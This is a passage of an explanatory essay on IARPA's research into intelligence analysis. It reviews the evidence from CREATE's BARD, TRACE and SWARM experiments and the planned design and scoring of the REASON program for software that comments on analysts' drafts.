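Expecting the official test to fail, the Monash team ran a smaller one and paid its participants. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 198 people to BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks they worked on three problems, two of them in two parts. Markers gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that a good explanation should contain. The average scores were these:

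| Problem | Points available | Individuals | BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams' advantage was between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the problem. (This is Glass's delta, a variant of Cohen's *d*, calculated here from the spread of the individuals' scores alone.) IARPA wanted 1.0 by the end of the third phase, so the result was well above the target. But the researchers had chosen problems that suit Bayesian networks especially well. The problem statements supplied exact probabilities, which real intelligence almost never does. Korb and colleagues say that supplying them made undisputed right answers possible, and that testing people's own estimates should come next.

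About half the participants in each group had dropped out by the end. During training, the BARD group lost 29 percent and the individuals 12 percent, so those who stayed with BARD may have been a more select group. The researchers reply that IARPA meant to offer such tools only to analysts who wanted them, so the people who stayed resembled the intended users. Their better argument is that the teams' advantage did not grow steadily as more people left. To check whether markers favored BARD's report format, the researchers disguised some reports from each group as the other's and found no effect on the scores.

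A bigger weakness is that the experiment compared groups with individuals. A BARD team had about five active members, and some groups would do better than an individual whatever software they used. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five reports is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Five people who worked separately and always picked their best report would therefore come close to BARD's smallest advantage of 1.4, though not to 2.2. Korb and colleagues did not test groups with Google Docs, partly because they lacked resources and partly because IARPA gave the comparison a lower priority. They think it "highly unlikely" that such groups would have outperformed BARD on these problems. They are probably right, but such groups could still have matched much of BARD's advantage over individuals.

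An earlier experiment by the same team gives better evidence that the software itself helps. People working alone with BARD beat people working alone with Microsoft Word by 0.8 standard deviations. BARD teams had a larger average advantage, 1.7, which Korb and colleagues take as a sign that working in groups adds to the benefit. The raw scores make this doubtful. Solo BARD users earned 48 percent of the available points, while BARD teams earned only 41 percent. The advantage doubled because the comparison group earned only 17 percent in the second experiment, compared with 32 percent in the first. The two experiments are also hard to compare because the first took place in a laboratory and paid bonuses for good answers.

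In another of the team's experiments, people did improve their diagrams after seeing those of supposed teammates. But the researchers had selected these diagrams from earlier participants' work, and a real group might offer worse suggestions.

### Flexible and structured methods

The Syracuse team, led by Jennifer Stromer-Galley, tested whether it helps to fix the order of a technique's steps. In a preregistered experiment, paid Mechanical Turk workers reasoned without help, with a conventional technique that prescribes the order of steps, or with TRACE. TRACE, the flexible method, produced the best reasoning. By mistake, some people in one comparison group could write comments on the source document, which affected 36 cases on one problem and 4 on another. If anything, this probably helped them and made TRACE's advantage look smaller.

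TRACE's result is compatible with BARD's success, even though BARD's users had to follow a much stricter procedure, because the two experiments used different kinds of problems. BARD's problems had correct numerical answers that people often get wrong without a formal method. In one, two causes could each explain the same event, and learning that one had occurred should have lowered the probability of the other. A formal method helps less when the difficulty is interpreting a messy set of documents. The official test failed, so nobody compared the systems on the same problems, and their effect sizes can't be used to rank them.

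### SWARM and professional analysts

SWARM's main test is the most relevant to intelligence agencies because the participants included professional analysts. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of analysts wrote on SWARM with reports that analysts wrote using their organizations' normal tools and methods. The SWARM reports were better reasoned (Cohen's *d* = 1.37). If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report scored higher than about 91 percent of the ordinary ones.

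This is encouraging, but SWARM's developers also ran the study. They compared one whole way of working with another, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from the software, the group or Contending Analyses, the technique they had developed.

Members of the public also used the platform. Van Gelder said their teams produced some of the best analytical work in the 2018 tests, according to the University of Melbourne's *Crowd power makes sense of the unfathomable*. As with ACE's volunteers, this is a reason to take outsiders seriously, but it is weaker evidence that they could replace analysts, because a fictional case gives professionals little chance to use their contacts, classified information or knowledge of a country.

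### Can raters recognize good reasoning?

In a 2019 study, Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people with graduate training in the humanities score 64 reports from CREATE. The raters used a version of the intelligence community's scoring guide, which is based on Directive 203. Even after a two-hour training session, individual raters agreed poorly, so a single score was a poor measure of a report's quality. Averages over several raters were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend at least three raters per report.

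Hunt Lab's contest in early 2020 followed this approach and signed up nine public teams and seven professional ones. The organizers planned to have three raters score each report without knowing who had written it, and then to average the scores. Reports also earned points for correct answers to factual sub-questions.

Reliable raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all prefer the better-written report. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested this with problems that had correct answers. SWARM teams had written 279 explanations of their answers. Raters saw two explanations for answers to the same problem and chose the better-justified one. When one answer was more accurate, 218 novices chose its explanation 62 percent of the time, and six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning chose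 it 74 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The experts judged only nine of the problems, and on those the gap was a little smaller, with experts at 76 percent and novices at 66.

So ratings track accuracy, but not very closely. On those nine problems, accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' preferences, 0.34 with the novices' preferences, and 0.27 with the length of the explanation alone. Longer explanations tend to support better answers, so a rater has some reason to favor them, but someone who only counted words would have done nearly as well as the novices.

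The experts did worst on a problem about probability. In a game show, 20 percent of the people in Group A and 60 percent of those in an equally large Group B have a flying license. A randomly chosen person has no license. How likely is it that this person belongs to Group A? One team wrote out Bayes' theorem but got 25 percent because it used the figures for people who had a license. Another counted 80 people without a license in Group A and 40 in Group B, and correctly answered 67 percent.

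Only 7 percent of the answers to this problem were correct, and the experts preferred the explanation of the more accurate answer 44 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the shortage of good answers made it harder to tell better answers from worse ones. But an agency would most need its reviewers when good answers are scarce, because most of the reports they read would be wrong. BARD's scoring avoided part of this difficulty by checking explanations against a list of correct points, which is possible only when someone already knows the solution.

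The expert raters also preferred the work of larger teams, although they did not know the teams' sizes. They chose explanations from teams of 21 over those from teams of 5 in about 85 percent of comparisons. This fits the case for crowds, but there were only four teams of each of these sizes, so a few unusually good or bad teams could have influenced the result. The raters saw almost no difference between teams of 10 and 15.

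### How the program ended

CREATE ended in February 2020, according to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*. Counting from January 2017, the first phase took up almost all of 2017 and 2018, and the second should have run until about May 2020. The program therefore stopped during the second phase, and the third never began. The Melbourne team was still collecting data for CREATE in the first half of 2019, so its SWARM project evidently continued past the first phase. IARPA's public pages list all four teams but don't show which of the other three also continued, and they give no reason for the early end.

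SWARM was soon used outside intelligence work. In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used it to compare ways of relaxing the country's COVID-19 restrictions. They finished their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, in three weeks and delivered it to the health minister. IARPA presents this as an example of the program's value. The project shows that a large group could use the platform to write a long report quickly, but without a comparison group, nobody knows whether the same researchers would have done worse with ordinary shared documents.

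## REASON: software that comments on an analyst's draft

IARPA's next program on reasoning, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), did not use crowds. An analyst would write a report as usual and then press a button, and software would point out evidence the analyst had overlooked and strong or weak steps in the argument. On the program's web page, *REASON*, IARPA compares the idea to a grammar checker. The software would not do the analysis or write the report.

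### Why IARPA changed its approach

The main reason for this approach was that analysts were short of time. Steven Rieber, who managed REASON and had managed CREATE, said analysts had told him that structured techniques took more time than they could spare. He said he had come to IARPA to find methods that "require much less time and effort", in an interview for DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel* shortly before the program's proposers' day in January 2023. Rieber is a philosopher who left university teaching after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to work on the intelligence community's methods. He developed the intelligence community's first joint course for new analysts, according to the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Seminar*.

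IARPA gave the same reason in its official notice, which HSToday reproduced. Many of the techniques take so long that analysts do not use them widely, whereas REASON's comments would appear "with no additional effort". Software might produce some of the comments by applying a structured technique by itself. IARPA's second reason was that REASON would have broader uses than earlier research on forecasting, because every analytic report contains evidence and reasoning.

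The promise of no additional effort is too strong. A writer can check a spelling correction at a glance, but an analyst who receives contrary evidence has to read the source and decide how far to trust it. The software saves time only if checking its suggestions takes less time than finding the same evidence without it.

IARPA has said little about how REASON relates to its predecessors. Its *Our Programs* describes CREATE and HFC as spin-offs of ACE but does not mention REASON. The clearest link is Rieber. He took over ACE from Jason Matheny, who had conceived it, according to ODNI, and The Sociable's *IARPA wants AI to ‘identify crucial overlooked info, automatically generate comments’* lists ACE, CREATE and HFC among the programs he led. HFC had at least one other manager, Seth Goldstein, who was running it in 2019, according to IARPA's *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019).

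Some of CREATE's researchers also took an interest in REASON. IARPA's *REASON Teaming Information* (2023), which lists people looking for partners, includes Gheorghe Tecuci of George Mason University, who helped develop Co-Arg, and Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who led the work on TRACE. Being listed doesn't mean that they submitted a bid or won a contract, or that IARPA based REASON on their systems.

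### Three tasks

Each team had to build software for three tasks:

- **Evidence.** Find up to eight further pieces of evidence for or against the draft's judgments, and put the most useful first.
- **Reasoning.** Find up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the draft's argument.
- **Comments.** Use these results to write comments that help the analyst improve the report.

The comments would appear inside a word processor, probably Microsoft Word. An analyst could ask for a few, revise the draft and ask for more. IARPA told bidders, in its published answers to 168 questions, that performers had to deliver the whole system as a package that ran without outside connections. They could include open models such as Meta's LLaMA, but their software could not send a draft to ChatGPT or GPT-4 over the internet. This requirement suited classified networks, but in 2023 it kept performers from using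 the strongest language models.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives "Curveball", an informant on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, as an example of what can go wrong. It cites a presidential commission's finding that he was a fabricator who had supplied virtually all of the intelligence community's information on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody gave policymakers the evidence of his fabrications.

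IARPA does not say exactly what the software would have written, but a useful comment might have been: "Your judgment depends almost entirely on one source. The three reports you cite all come from him, and two other reports cast doubt on his account. Look for independent confirmation or lower your confidence." The evidence task would have supplied the two reports that cast doubt on the source, and the reasoning task would have shown that the three supporting reports all came from him.

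The software can make such a comment only if someone has written the doubts down and it can search the document. One bidder wanted the software to also describe evidence that would strengthen a claim if someone could find it, which would help analysts decide what information to request. IARPA replied that in the tests, systems could cite only documents in the collection provided. That makes scoring easier, but when a judgment depends on one informant, the most valuable comment may be about missing evidence. Analysts who had already dismissed the contrary evidence about Curveball could also have dismissed a comment about it.

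### How IARPA planned to test the software

In each round of testing, every performer would get the same set of about 25 problems for each task, and the next round would use new problems. The systems would search a collection of at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets, along with public reports similar to intelligence analysis. The test and evaluation team would write draft reports like those of intelligence analysts, on subjects from military affairs to the environment.

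The testers would also retrain the systems on classified documents and test them again, which would show whether a system that worked on news articles also worked on the material analysts use. Performers would receive only an unclassified summary of the results, even if they had security clearances, so they might learn that their software did badly on classified reports without seeing the mistakes.

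**Scoring the evidence.** IARPA planned to sort evidence into kinds and reduce the value of repeats. For a report on a possible invasion, the kinds might be troop movements, leaders' public statements and similar cases from the past. Without this rule, a system could fill its list with eight news stories about the same troop movement. Each might be relevant, but those after the first would tell the analyst little.

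The measure was a version of discounted cumulative gain, which search-engine researchers use to score ranked lists. It gives each item points for relevance and divides them by a number that grows with the item's position, so items near the top count more. In a common version, the divisor is log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for the first item, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third.

Suppose a system finds two reports of troop movements, each with a relevance of 3, and a leader's speech with a relevance of 2. If a repeat is worth half, the second troop report counts as 1.5. The two sensible orders score as follows:

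Troops, troops, speech (3, 3, 2): 3 + 1.5/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.95

Troops, speech, troops (3, 2, 3): 3 + 2/1.585 + 1.5/2 = 5.01

Because of the reduction for repeats, the system scores higher when it puts the speech second, even though the speech is less relevant than the other troop report. Without the reduction, the first order would score higher, at 5.89 to 5.76.

The final score would be the list's score divided by the best possible score. If the best is 5.01, the first order gets 0.99, so a slightly repetitive order barely lowers the final score. Leaving out the speech lowers it more. If a third troop report, counted at a quarter of its relevance, replaced the speech, the list would score 4.32, or 0.86 of the best.

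The public document did not include the exact formula, so the halving and the logarithm here are only plausible choices. IARPA confirmed that relevance would come first and that if two lists were equally relevant, the one with less repetition near the top would score higher.

The testers would work out the best possible list by searching the collection by hand and then adding any better evidence that the performers' systems found. This is sensible, because nobody can read 25 years of news for each problem. But a perfect score would only mean that a system had matched the best evidence anyone found, and a crucial article that every system and tester missed would not lower any score.

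**Scoring the reasoning.** For this task, one bidder's question refers to F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's points that are correct, and recall is the share of the known strengths and weaknesses that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the testers know of ten strengths and weaknesses, and a system offers eight points, six of them on the testers' list, its precision is 0.75 (six of eight), its recall is 0.60 (six of ten) and its F1 is 0.67. The bidder objected that any real report has many more strengths and weaknesses than the testers could list. IARPA answered that it would not penalize a system for valid points missing from the list.

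Another bidder asked whether systems should name eight weaknesses and no strengths, since strengths need no repair. IARPA said the scoring would not distinguish between strengths and weaknesses. A system could therefore score well by praising the sound parts of a draft, which would do little for the analyst. Choosing what to tell the analyst was part of the comments task, in which the testers would judge whether the comments were correct, appropriate and clear.

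Each of the program's two phases would end with a test in which participants, working alone, would write or revise reports with the software's help. Raters would score the finished reports on six of the tradecraft standards in Directive 203: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

This was the most important test, because a system can make correct comments that nobody acts on. If the control group also worked alone, the test would avoid the main weakness of the BARD experiment, which compared groups with individuals. One bidder doubted that there would be enough reports to distinguish the systems from the control condition, and IARPA left the details to a later test plan. The doubt was reasonable. By the usual calculation, an experiment needs about 64 reports in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation,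 so four performers and a control group would need about 320.

### Sound reasoning and persuasive writing

The final exam would work only if the raters could recognize good reasoning. IARPA had been looking for a way to measure the quality of reasoning since 2021, when it asked researchers for methods that would work on real, complex issues, including those where the truth may never be known. It was less interested in artificial problems that supply all the relevant information, as CREATE's fictional cases had. It preferred objective measures and asked how each method would separate the quality of the reasoning from that of the writing.

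IARPA had apparently not settled the matter by 2023. The announcement required systems to distinguish "apparent" strengths and weaknesses from real ones, and the published questions include three requests to explain the difference. IARPA answered each time that a report can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned. This explains the distinction, but not how a rater or a program could make it.

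The two are hard to separate because good reasoning also tends to persuade, and because the worst faults may not be visible in the text. A report based on Curveball could have been clear, detailed and consistent. A rater who did not know that all its sources were the same man, or that other reports contradicted him, would have had little reason to mark it down. CREATE's raters had similar trouble with a probability problem, where even experts often preferred the explanation of the less accurate answer.

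Software that comments on drafts could make the problem worse. If its comments lead people to explain more fully and organize their points more neatly, the raters may give higher scores to arguments that are no better. IARPA wanted comments on evidence and logic, not style, but an analyst who rewrites a paragraph to answer such a comment will usually change its style too.

Testers could check for this by writing up one sound argument twice, once clearly and once clumsily, then doing the same with an argument that contains a serious flaw. Good raters should mark down the flaw much more than the clumsy prose. The reasoning task suits this check because the testers write the drafts and can plant flaws in them. In the final exam the participants write the reports, so nobody knows in advance what is wrong with them. The testers could still check the accuracy of the judgments if they chose questions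 whose answers they knew.

### What became of the program

IARPA published the announcement on 20 March 2023, and proposals were due on 8 May. It planned a first phase of 24 months and a second of 18. If work began by the end of 2023, the final exam for the first phase would have taken place by the end of 2025, and the program would run until about the middle of 2027.

There is no public sign that any of this happened. In August 2026 the program's page still described its aims in the future tense and named no performers, testing partner or results. IARPA does not seem to have announced any awards or a cancellation.

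The most likely explanation is that IARPA never awarded the contracts. Its pages for ACE and CREATE name the teams, and university researchers in those programs published papers that acknowledged its funding. A program of REASON's size with university teams would probably have produced similar public records after more than three years. But IARPA may have hired companies that do not publish, so this is a guess.

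The agency has changed a good deal since then. In August 2025 IARPA made Ashwini Deshpande, whose field is computer vision and machine learning, acting director of its analysis office. In April 2026 it opened five new AI programs (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS and MOVES) and linked them to "ODNI 2.0", the plan to reorganize and shrink the intelligence director's office (IARPA, 2026). IARPA has not said whether the cuts affected REASON. If it did drop the program at the award stage, it probably did so well before the cuts, since proposals were due in 2023.

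None of the five programs looks like a successor. They are meant to draw useful information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs, trends in language and online videos. That might give analysts more evidence, but IARPA mentions nothing in its announcement that would review how analysts use it.

### From comments to whole reports

Rieber told DefenseScoop that software able to write full intelligence reports better and faster than people was "still a long way off". Programs that wrote essays still made glaring errors, and they would have to compete with analysts who had worked on a topic for years. He also thought it was good that REASON had a more modest goal. An automated report would have to be almost perfect because officials act on it, but an analyst can ignore a bad comment.

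The last argument sets a standard that human analysts do not meet, as Curveball shows. A fairer question is whether software makes fewer or less serious errors than the people it would replace. Bad comments are also not quite harmless, because they take time to check and an analyst may accept a wrong one.

Other researchers were already working on automated reports. *SmartBook* (2023) presents a system that generates situation reports for intelligence analysts, with funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. These reports mainly summarize events, which is easier than judging what those events mean. But language models have since matched superforecasters on a leading test, so Rieber's point about expertise is now much weaker. A good forecast still does not guarantee a good explanation, and public news differs from classified evidence.

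Researchers have also continued to study systems in which a person and a language model work on an argument together. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that breaks documents into the six parts of an argument identified by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the Curveball case, the claim would be that Iraq had mobile weapons facilities, and the grounds would be the informant's reports. The warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects the two, would be that he was telling the truth. The other parts are backing for the warrant, qualifiers that limit the claim, and rebuttals.

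The model can find evidence and propose additions or changes, but nothing enters the working argument until the user accepts it. This gives the user more control than a list of comments would, but also more work. The approach is closer to Co-Arg than to REASON, except that a language model now does much of the work of breaking down the documents.

Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and demonstrated it on an intelligence case. The participants distinguished the role of a piece of evidence in an argument from the weight it deserved, which depended on its credibility, authority and recency. An argument diagram can show that a claim depends on Curveball's reports, but someone still has to find out whether he is lying.

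Four people are too few to show whether such a tool improves anyone's arguments, and none of them came from intelligence work. REASON's final exam would have given much better evidence because it would have scored the finished reports. The exam could also have tested Rieber's prediction if it had included one more condition, in which a language model wrote the whole report.
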